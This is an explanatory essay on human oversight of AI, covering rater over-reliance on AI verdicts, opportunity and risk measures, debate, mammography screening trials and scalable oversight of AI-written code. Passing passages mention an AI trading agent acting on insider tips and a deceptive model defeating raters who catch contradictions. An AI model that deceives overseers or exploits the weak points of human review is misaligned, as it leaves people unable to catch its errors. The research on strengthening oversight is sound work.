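The 45% is calculated from the other figures. Reasoning and verdicts helped raters a lot when the AI was right and hurt them about as much when it was wrong. Since the AI was wrong on two fifths of these sentences, the two effects largely cancelled out. Search results with quotes were the only display that significantly improved overall accuracy.

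Raters clearly over-relied on the AI when they saw its overall verdict with either its reasoning or its confidence. When they saw only the verdict, or the reasoning without a verdict, the drop in accuracy was small enough to be due to chance. A likely explanation is that an argument for the verdict gives raters a reason to abandon their own view, even if the argument is wrong, and a bare verdict does not. Quotes show raters what the AI noticed without its conclusion, and they can still be useful when that conclusion is wrong.

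Selecting the quotes seems to have mattered. Raters who saw only the search results took longer per sentence than any other group but were no more accurate than unaided raters.

Neither warnings nor a bonus stopped raters from relying too much on the AI. Every display warned that the AI's information could be misleading. In a separate test, the researchers offered raters a bonus equal to their hourly pay if at least 80% of their verdicts were right. On the sentences the AI got wrong, these raters still did significantly worse when they saw its reasoning and verdicts than when they had no help.

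### Help that stopped working

When the researchers repeated the experiment with the same pool of raters, unaided accuracy on the 280 sentences was 74.1%, up from 67.3% and about the same as the earlier raters' accuracy with search results and quotes. Search results and quotes no longer made a significant difference, and the full display with confidence lowered accuracy to 70.0%.

The researchers attribute the change to practice, since many raters had done this task or similar ones before. The better raters may also have been more likely to return. Either way, raters who can already find good evidence gain less from the AI's quotes, but its wrong verdicts can still mislead them.

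Practice may also have raised the 91.3% result, which came from a run open to people who had taken part before, while the 89.3% came from the first round. In the later experiment, where assisted and unaided raters worked during the same period, hybridisation reached 90.5% with search results and quotes and 90.3% without them. The ten-group comparison is better evidence that quotes help inexperienced raters.

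### Opportunity and risk

In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) tested people and models on a wider range of oversight tasks. In October 2026, they reported results for 3,957 items from eight datasets, with 416 raters recruited through Prolific. Raters decided, for example, whether an AI's message was deceptive, whether a household robot should refuse a task, or whether an AI agent had behaved suspiciously. At least three people judged each item under each condition, and the most common answer counted as the human answer.

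The researchers define two quantities:

opportunity = P(people right and AI wrong)

risk = P(people wrong and AI right)

Opportunity is the share of items on which people could correct the AI, and risk is the share on which they could replace its right answer with a wrong one. A perfect selector would choose the right answer whenever either party had it, which gives

accuracy with perfect selection = AI's accuracy + opportunity

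The accuracy of perfect selection also equals people's accuracy plus the risk, so it exceeds the better party's accuracy by the smaller of the two quantities. The table compares unaided people with Claude Sonnet 4.6, using values calculated from the published figures.

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| People right | 49.8% | 12.7% (opportunity) |
| People wrong | 15.5% (risk) | 22.0% |

People were right on 62.5% of items and Sonnet on 65.3%. Perfect selection would give 78.0%, which equals the union when each item has a single correct answer. If people's and Sonnet's errors were independent, both would be wrong on only 13.0% of items, and the opportunity would be 21.7%.

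People still added more than a second model did. On the items kept for testing, perfect selection would give 74.9% between Sonnet and Gemini 3 Flash, 78.1% between Gemini and people, and 79.1% between Sonnet and people.

The size of the opportunity depends on the tasks chosen. Shi and colleagues looked for datasets on which a model scored below 70%, and they rejected some on which it scored about 96%. If a model is right on 96% of items, the opportunity can't be more than 4%. The 12.7% therefore applies to tasks that these models find hard. Neither model was its developer's strongest.

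### Fewer corrections with help

The researchers tried two kinds of assistance. In one, raters saw up to three candidate answers from Sonnet, each with a short rationale. The answers were in random order, with no sign of which one Sonnet preferred. In the other, Gemini broke the question into smaller ones, filled in the answers it was confident about and left the rest to the rater.

| People's accuracy | Unaided | With Sonnet's candidate answers | Unaided | With Gemini's subtasks |
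|---|---|---|---|---|
| All items | 62.5% | 61.7% | 62.5% | 64.5% |
| Items that model got wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% | 36.2% | 21.8% |

On the items the model got right, accuracy rose by 7.3 points with candidate answers and 11.5 points with subtasks. But raters became less able to catch the model's mistakes, so a company that looked only at the first row would wrongly conclude that subtasks improved its oversight. The opportunity fell from 12.7% to about 7% with candidate answers, and from 13.2% to about 8% with subtasks.

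The small overall drop in accuracy with candidate answers comes entirely from one dataset of 300 factual questions, where it fell by 26.3 points. Sonnet had no web search when helping raters with these questions. On the other seven datasets combined, accuracy rose by slightly over a point, so both kinds of assistance could look helpful while reducing corrections.

In the robot dataset, raters with help were also worse at rejecting unsafe plans. On detailed plans that the robot should have refused, accuracy was 89.7% without help, 81.2% with candidate answers and 84.9% with subtasks.

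Candidate answers often led raters to misjudge what was on screen rather than fail to notice it. When Sonnet's preferred answer was wrong but another answer on screen was right, raters who picked one of the candidates chose the right one only 11% of the time in the deception dataset and 16% of the time in a dataset about which of two replies a user had preferred. Raters couldn't see which answer Sonnet preferred, so its rationale for that answer was probably more persuasive than its rationales for the others.

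One item in the deception dataset concerned an AI trading agent that bought shares after receiving insider tips. It told its manager about the tips and said it had considered them without acting on them directly. The answer key classed this as not deceptive because the message disclosed the role of the tips, and all three unaided raters agreed. All three raters who saw candidate answers called it deceptive, even though the right answer was on screen. They also reported less confidence than the unaided raters. Sonnet made the same mistake, but its confidence was low enough that a hybridisation rule would have sent the item to a person. That person would have corrected the mistake only if they had worked unaided.

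Subtasks could also lead raters away from a correct answer. One question asked for a Danish film director born exactly 24 years after a Danish singer-songwriter and 60 years after a Danish film producer. The expected answer was Nicolas Winding Refn. One of the three unaided raters found it, and so did Gemini when it answered alone, but all three raters who worked through Gemini's subtasks got it wrong. Gemini had filled in a different starting fact for each of them, and each ended up with a different director. One rater's first round of subtasks turned up Refn's name, but the second round led away from it.

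The subtasks often left people with little to find for themselves. In a dataset of questions about cultures around the world, Gemini filled in 96% of the subtasks and left none blank in 86.5% of sessions. Most raters were therefore reviewing Gemini's answers, although the method was meant to divide the work between the rater and the AI.

These comparisons don't prove that the assistance caused the drop in corrections. The researchers ran the conditions as separate studies and did not report assigning people at random, and only 11 people rated the robot dataset without assistance. Each kind of assistance also used a different model, so the effect of the assistance can't be separated from the effect of the model. On two datasets, the models could search the web when they answered alone but not when they assisted people. The raters were crowd workers, and experts might have kept more of their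 own correct answers.

However, the drop is unlikely to be only an artefact. There was a similar drop in the fact-checking experiment when raters saw verdicts with reasoning, and the groups in that experiment came from one pool and worked during the same period.

### Choosing between people and the model

If assistance leads people to correct the AI less often, an alternative is hybridisation, which uses a rule to choose between the human's and the AI's answer on each item. This improves on the AI alone only if the rule gives people more items that they get right and the AI gets wrong than items that they get wrong and the AI gets right. Shi and colleagues tested 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure, calibration method and human-AI pairing, some with assisted raters. Even when they picked the best rule for each combination after seeing the results, accuracy averaged 0.3 points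 below that of the human or the AI alone, whichever was more accurate.

Some pairings did slightly better. Over all the test items, the best rule for choosing between Sonnet's answer and an unaided person's was right 68.0% of the time, compared with 67.0% for Sonnet alone. Choosing perfectly would have added 12 points.

One reason is that the models' stated confidence only weakly predicted whether they were right. In random pairs of one right and one wrong answer, Sonnet's confidence was higher for the right answer 73% of the time and Gemini's 68%, where chance would be 50%. A rule that combined Gemini's confidence with people's always chose Gemini's answer, so it missed all 418 items on which people could have corrected Gemini.

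Questions on which an AI has low confidence may also be hard for people. When Sonnet's five attempts at a question disagreed substantially and only one party was right, people were right more often on the cultural questions (33 against 17) and Sonnet more often on the reasoning puzzles (17 against 11). The fact-checking experiment had the advantage of covering a single task, on which people were reliably better than the AI when it was unsure.

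### Confirmation bias

Confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes, could weaken oversight because raters who know that a model is usually right will expect it to be right again. Recchia and colleagues told participants that the model was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time", and tested two kinds of help on questions about law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language.

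In the larger test, 106 freelancers each answered 48 two-choice questions. They read GPT-4's answer and its reasoning, then spent about 20 minutes researching each question online. Half also received a list of things to look up, which GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. Participants with the list were right 73% of the time, and those without it 74%. GPT-4 was right 75% of the time, so participants would have done about as well by accepting all its answers.

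The lists failed even though experts judged that, for every question GPT-4 had got wrong, at least one item was likely to lead a non-expert toward the right answer. Participants in both groups became more confident in GPT-4's answers after their research, even when those answers were wrong. Confirmation bias could explain this, though some of the evidence they found online may also have been misleading.

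In the other experiment, 192 people discussed four questions each with GPT-3.5. People were right 55% of the time before the conversation and 71% after it, still below the model's 75%. In 72 conversations, people reached the right answer even though the model had been wrong when the researchers asked it directly. In 20 of these, the model gave the right answer during the conversation. In 40, people caught it contradicting itself or worked out the answer from its replies to several questions. Recchia and colleagues point out that catching contradictions would not work against a model that is consistently wrong or skilled at deception. Both models are now very old, and current ones may contradict themselves less.

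### Arguments for both sides

Debate is meant to counter this problem by giving the judge a case against the model's preferred answer. In the GPT-3.5 experiment, half of the participants read the model's arguments for both answers before the conversation. They were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for the others, but the planned tests found no significant benefit. On questions the model had got wrong, people who had read both arguments were clearly more accurate, but the researchers had not planned that comparison, so it needs repeating. They note that Kenton and others had earlier found a similar pattern with weak language models as judges.

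In the fact-checking experiment, raters who saw opposing outputs did not over-rely on the AI, but they were no more accurate than unaided raters when its verdict was right. The display may have been a poor test of debate, because it contained twice as much text as any other and the researchers had not trained the model to argue for both sides. They suggest that raters may have ignored the opposing outputs.

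Both experiments used a single round of arguments, whereas debaters in a longer exchange can answer each other. *Human-AI Complementarity* reviews earlier experiments and concludes that debate helps when the debaters have information the judge lacks, such as when people judge answers about a story they haven't read. When judges had the same information as the debaters, they benefited little, and extra rounds made no difference.

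A debater who has read a story the judge hasn't can quote passages the judge would otherwise never see. When both have the same information, an opposing argument can still draw the judge's attention to something they overlooked, or it can simply make them trust the model less. Either could explain why people corrected more of GPT-3.5's mistakes after reading both sides. To tell which, researchers would have to ask judges to list the points behind their verdicts.

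## Working arrangements that keep both sets of findings

Written lists are useful in everyday work as well as in research. If a person and an AI each record what they found before seeing the other's list, someone may still reject a correct finding, but there will still be a record of it.

The union assumption holds only if the AI reports everything it would have found alone, the person searches fully and considers every item the AI shows, and no correct finding is lost afterwards. Each arrangement below protects some of these conditions, sometimes while weakening another.

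### Searching before seeing the AI's findings

In one arrangement, the person searches alone and records their findings before seeing the AI's. This keeps the AI's findings from influencing the person's search, and the record shows afterwards whether the person dropped any correct findings.

In *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, Kunar had twenty people with no medical training look through 1,000 mammograms with the computer's marks visible from the start, and 1,000 where the marks appeared only after they had given a first answer. One image in ten contained a cancer. Of the images with cancer, 60% had a red box around the cancer, 20% had a box around a different spot, and 20% had no box.

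People missed 21% of the cancers when the marks came later, compared with 29% when the marks were there from the start, and false alarms did not differ significantly. The delay clearly helped on images where the mark was in the wrong place. When the mark was in the right place, people did worse with the delay, missing 11% of cancers instead of 6%. Kunar suggests that some of them had already decided there was no cancer and dismissed a mark that contradicted them. Searching first therefore preserved more of what people found themselves but lost some of what the software found.

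The value of that trade depends on how often the software is right. If the miss rates for each kind of image stayed the same, the delay would stop reducing misses once the software correctly marked somewhere between 74% and 85% of cancers. The range reflects uncertainty about how the paper averaged its results. Current software may do better than that, but people also tend to search less when marks are more reliable, as those looking for a T did, and this would make a delay more valuable.

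The experiment may also overstate what people saw. Any "present" answer counted as finding the cancer, so someone who reacted to a misplaced box could get credit without noticing the cancer. People gave their second answer in about half a second, so few could have searched the image again.

Knowing that marks will appear can also make the first search less thorough. Kunar describes eye-tracking research by Du-Crow and others in which people using the software looked at less of the image before the marks appeared than people without it did. Withholding the AI's output altogether on some cases, without saying which, might discourage this.

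Making the AI optional creates a different problem, because people often don't consult it. In another of Kunar's experiments, people could ask for the marks after answering, but did so on only 34% of images. They missed 32% of the cancers, compared with 26% when the marks appeared automatically, although their false alarm rate was lower, at 17% rather than 30%.

### Making people commit first

Having to answer before seeing the AI's advice is a cognitive forcing function, a step designed to interrupt quick judgments and make people think. Checklists and diagnostic "time-outs" are others. Buçinca and colleagues found in *To Trust or to Think* (2021) that such steps reduced over-reliance on AI compared with explaining its recommendations. However, people tended to like and trust a system less when they performed better with it, and those who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more than others.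 *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) notes that people often find the most effective steps frustrating or cumbersome, so staff may look for ways around them.

Over-reliance is about which answers people accept, so a reduction in it is only indirect evidence that committing to an answer first helps them notice more. Amoei and colleagues cite a 2014 trial by Sherbino and others in which cognitive forcing did not reduce diagnostic errors among medical students.

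The two results are compatible. The trial tried to correct biases in the students' own reasoning, and pausing to reconsider can't supply a diagnosis that a student doesn't know. Committing to a diagnosis before consulting an AI is meant only to keep people from losing one they already have, which is easier.

### Keeping the person's conclusions from the AI

To preserve what it would have found alone, the AI has to work without seeing the person's conclusions. Telling it to be independent is not enough, as the trial by Everett and colleagues showed when the AI repeated clinicians' diagnoses back to them. Software can run the AI on the case file before the person types anything and save its list of findings. The person can still discuss the case with the AI later, because the saved list won't change.

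Amoei and colleagues recommend that clinicians always record their own judgment before seeing the model's output. They also suggest treating disagreement as a safety signal and sending the case to an independent second clinician.

The drawback is that the AI may lose facts along with opinions. A physician who has examined the patient knows things that aren't in the file, and the AI needs them. A form could give the AI the physician's observations without the diagnoses, but the two are hard to separate completely. A physician who suspects a heart attack will probably ask about chest pain and write down the answer, while leaving out symptoms that seem irrelevant.

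### What a merged list has to achieve

Once both lists exist, someone can merge them and send the disputed items to a third reader. This guards against the person skipping the AI's findings or being talked out of their own, but merging adds a step at which findings from either list can be lost.

Suppose a program has 100 real flaws. A person finds 60 of them and an AI finds 70, with 45 in common, so their combined lists contain 60 + 70 − 45 = 85 of the flaws. The person also raises 20 false alarms and the AI raises 60, with no overlap.

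| | Real flaws | False alarms | Items to review |
|---|---|---|---|
| On both lists | 45 | 0 | 45 |
| Only on the person's list | 15 | 20 | 35 |
| Only on the AI's list | 25 | 60 | 85 |
| Merged list | 85 | 80 | 165 |

The merged process finds more real flaws than the AI alone only if the reviewer keeps more than 70 of the 85, or 82%. In general, the share the reviewer keeps has to be larger than the number of real flaws the AI found divided by the number in the two lists combined, counting shared flaws once.

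Accepting items that appear on both lists without checking them makes the review easier. The reviewer then checks the 120 items that appear on only one list, which would take ten hours at five minutes each. Of these, 40 are real, and the reviewer has to keep more than 25 of them, or 63%. This shortcut is safe only if the person and the AI rarely raise the same false alarm.

A reviewer who kept 80% of the disputed real flaws and a quarter of the false alarms would finish with 77 real flaws and 20 false alarms, compared with 70 and 60 for the AI alone. If the reviewer kept only 60% of the disputed real flaws, the total would be 69, one fewer than the AI found alone, but many teams would accept that to avoid 40 false alarms.

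### An AI as an independent reader of mammograms

In much of Europe, two radiologists already read each screening mammogram separately, and if either sees something suspicious, a panel usually decides whether to recall the woman for more tests. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a systematic review, describes three ways to add AI. The AI can act as an independent reader, decide how many people read each scan, or mark the image for a person who makes the decision.

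ScreenTrustCAD, a trial at a Stockholm hospital, used AI as an independent reader. *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2023) reports results for 55,581 women. Two radiologists and an AI read every scan without seeing one another's assessments. If any of them flagged a scan, it went to a panel of two radiologists, who could see the AI's output. The researchers could then work out what each combination of readers would have found.

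| Initial readers | Scans sent to the panel | Women recalled | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists | 4,104 (7.4%) | 1,629 (2.9%) | 250 |
| One radiologist and AI | 4,972 (8.9%) | 1,556 (2.8%) | 261 |
| AI only | 3,162 (5.7%) | 861 (1.5%) | 246 |
| Two radiologists and AI | 6,002 (10.8%) | 1,716 (3.1%) | 269 |

One radiologist and the AI together found more cancers than two radiologists did, and more than the AI did alone. Of the 269 cancers, the AI and at least one radiologist both flagged 227, only radiologists flagged 23, and only the AI flagged 19, marking the right place in all 19.

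Adding the AI to two radiologists led to 87 more recalls and the detection of 19 more cancers, or about 5 extra recalls per extra cancer. Adding one radiologist to the AI led to 695 more recalls and the detection of 15 more cancers, or about 46 per extra cancer. The second comparison is less certain because panels in the trial knew what the radiologists had thought, and might have made different decisions about the AI's flags without that information.

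### Cancers that panels dismissed

The AI alone flagged 1,898 of the scans, and the panels dismissed 1,811 of them, most of which were surely false alarms. But according to AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?*, panels recalled 4.6% of women flagged only by the AI and 14.2% of those flagged by just one radiologist. Of the women recalled, 22% of those flagged by the AI had cancer, compared with 3.4% of those flagged by a radiologist.

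This suggests that panels held the AI's flags to a higher standard. Dembrower and colleagues think that knowing two colleagues had seen nothing suspicious nudged panels toward dismissing those flags. Panels might have found more cancers by accepting more of the AI's flags, but these averages can't prove it, since the dismissed flags may have been much weaker than the accepted ones. The trial did not test women who weren't recalled, so follow-up is needed to show how many cancers the panels missed.

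Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) avoided that wait by using old scans in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*. The scans came from 45,602 women at two London centres, with records of cancers diagnosed over the following 39 months. An AI made by Google replaced the second reader, and 22 human readers working in pairs decided the cases that needed arbitration. One centre arbitrated only disagreements, while the other arbitrated every proposed recall.

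| Share flagged | Two readers, before arbitration | Two readers, after | Reader and AI, before arbitration | Reader and AI, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at that screening | 100% | 92.6% | 99.1% | 92.3% |
| Cancers that appeared before the next screening | 15.4% | 5.9% | 32.4% | 8.8% |
| Cancers found at the next screening | 12.8% | 5.5% | 34.0% | 8.1% |
| All of these cancers | 55.7% | 48.0% | 65.4% | 49.2% |
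| Women without cancer | 8.7% | 3.5% | 11.8% | 3.2% |

Before arbitration, a reader and the AI flagged over twice as many of the later cancers as two readers did, but arbitration removed nearly all of this advantage.

The pairs kept about 75% of the cancers that either the reader or the AI had flagged. They would have had to keep about 92% to find as many as the AI alone, which flagged roughly 60% of all the cancers. That 60% was calculated from how often the AI marked anything on a scan. But the pairs raised false alarms for only 3.2% of women without cancer, compared with 7% for the AI alone.

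The pairs dismissed 93 cancers that the AI had flagged, 80 of which were found only later. Some of these dismissals look like failures of judgment, because the pairs could see the AI's boxes. But among the 84 women whose cancer's location the researchers knew, the AI had boxed a cancer in 48 and only other areas in 36, so it had not really found the cancer in those 36. Some cancers may also have been too faint to confirm when the scan was taken, even for a pair who looked in the right place.

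Warren and colleagues suggest that the AI's extra boxes in the wrong places may have led readers to distrust the correct ones. Three quarters of the 93 women also had earlier mammograms, which the readers could compare but the AI did not use. A reader who saw no change since the last scan had a reason to overrule the AI. Showing how confident the AI is in each box might help, but telling panels to trust it more would bring back false alarms, because the pairs had correctly overruled it on 2,307 scans without cancer.

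Another option is to hide where a finding came from, so that reviewers can't hold the AI to a different standard. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* describes a study in which second readers didn't know, for half of the 220 cases, whether a radiologist or an AI had made the annotations. The drawback is that reviewers may lose useful information if one party's findings are more often right.

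Merging also moved work to the panels. Arbitrations rose from 891 to 2,158 at one centre and from 2,558 to 3,125 at the other. Even so, the researchers estimate that total reading time would fall by 36% and 44%, assuming an arbitration takes five times as long as a single reading.

### Sorting scans and delaying the marks

MASAI, the Swedish trial of 105,934 women, combined several arrangements. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) explain in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* that the AI gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read each scan scoring 1 to 9, and two read each scan scoring 10, about 7% of the total. Radiologists could see the score from the start, but the software hid its marks until they turned them on, which their instructions told them to do at the end of their own reading.

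Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026) have since reported the trial's main outcome, the rate of interval cancers, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*. Interval cancers are those that screening misses and that are found before the next round or within two years.

| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 (2.1%) | 1,027 (1.9%) |
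| Cancers found | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

AI-supported screening found 76 more cancers with almost no extra false alarms. About 82 interval cancers followed, compared with 93 without AI support, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Most of the 76 extra cancers would therefore probably not have been found before the next screening. Finding them early may still improve treatment, but some might never have caused harm.

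The trial shows that the arrangement as a whole worked better than two radiologists. It had no group in which radiologists saw the marks from the start, so it can't show whether hiding them helped. It also had no AI-only group, so it can't show how many of the AI's findings the radiologists lost. The radiologists recalled only 38.9% of the women whom the AI placed in its highest-risk group, despite instructions to recall all of them except obvious false positives.

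### Evidence without a verdict, and questions about what is missing

MASAI showed radiologists the AI's overall assessment first and its evidence later. The opposite arrangement shows people evidence but no verdict, which makes it easier for them to keep a right answer that the AI would have contradicted. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, this helped inexperienced fact-checkers without misleading them, but it stopped helping once they had practised. People have to reach the conclusion themselves, which takes effort, and an AI that selects the evidence still directs their attention to what it detected.

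MASAI's designers wanted the AI's score to influence radiologists. They expected radiologists to raise fewer false alarms when the score was low and to miss fewer cancers when it was high. The risk is that radiologists also search less carefully when the AI gives a low score to a mammogram that shows a cancer.

A person can also ask the AI what is missing from their own list. The AI's answer is then easier to take in, because the person reads only the new items. In the example with 100 flaws, this cuts the AI's list from 130 items to 85. But an AI that reads the person's list before searching may just repeat it. Asking what is missing also implies that something is, which may encourage the AI to invent problems.

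The safer order is for the AI to search alone first, and for a separate step to compare the two saved lists. That comparison also needs checking, because it can count the same flaw twice when the descriptions differ, or merge two flaws that are described similarly. The evidence for this arrangement is indirect and comes mostly from experiments showing how much a model's list changes after it reads someone else's.

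### Applying this to scalable oversight

A developer whose raters check AI-written code with help from an AI critic could require an unaided review of a random sample, since requiring one for everything would defeat the critic's purpose. Raters would list the flaws they found before seeing the critic's comments, and on some items they would never see the comments. Other raters would review the same items with the critic from the start. Saving all of these lists, along with the critic's own, would show which flaws the critic and each group of raters found, and which ones the assisted raters missed.

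The sample needs about 425 items in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in corrections like the one Shi and colleagues found, from 12.7% of items to about 7%. If people could correct a better AI on only 1% of items, detecting a drop by half would take nearly 4,700 items in each condition.

Developers should report these losses alongside accuracy, since accuracy can rise while people catch fewer of the AI's mistakes. They could capture most of the losses by counting the real flaws that unaided raters found but assisted raters missed, and the real flaws that the critic raised but raters rejected. Keeping the rejected comments would also let developers check them against failures that appear after release, much as Warren and colleagues used later diagnoses to find cancers that readers had dismissed.

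Tests also need to include errors the AI makes when it is confident. Sending people only the items the AI is unsure about saves effort, but then they never see its confident errors. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, the AI was wrong on about 236 of 1,918 sentences, and about 125 of those errors were on sentences that didn't go to a person because the AI was confident. A developer could also send raters a random sample of the confident verdicts. In that experiment, a sample of 100 would have included about eight errors. Real errors make a better test than planted ones because people may spot planted ones more easily.

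### When people find nothing unaided

All of this assumes that people can find something without help. Suppose the person in the example finds only 5 of the 100 flaws, and the AI also finds 4 of those. The union is then 71, and the merged process beats the AI's 70 only if the reviewer keeps every real flaw. If the person finds none, merging adds nothing to the AI's list, and asking the person for a list first wastes time.

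People may still be able to judge flaws they could not have found, like the lawyers who check a few lines of a very long contract. But a reviewer who can't recognise a subtle flaw even when the AI points to it will reject the AI's finding, as the pairs of readers may have done with faint cancers. The developer then needs evidence that is easier for people to check, or a second AI that makes different errors from the first.

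Measurement also gets harder, because the log of unassisted findings will be empty and experts may not be able to tell which of the AI's findings are correct. A developer can test the process on easier work where the flaws are known, but good results there don't guarantee that the process will work on tasks too hard for people to check.
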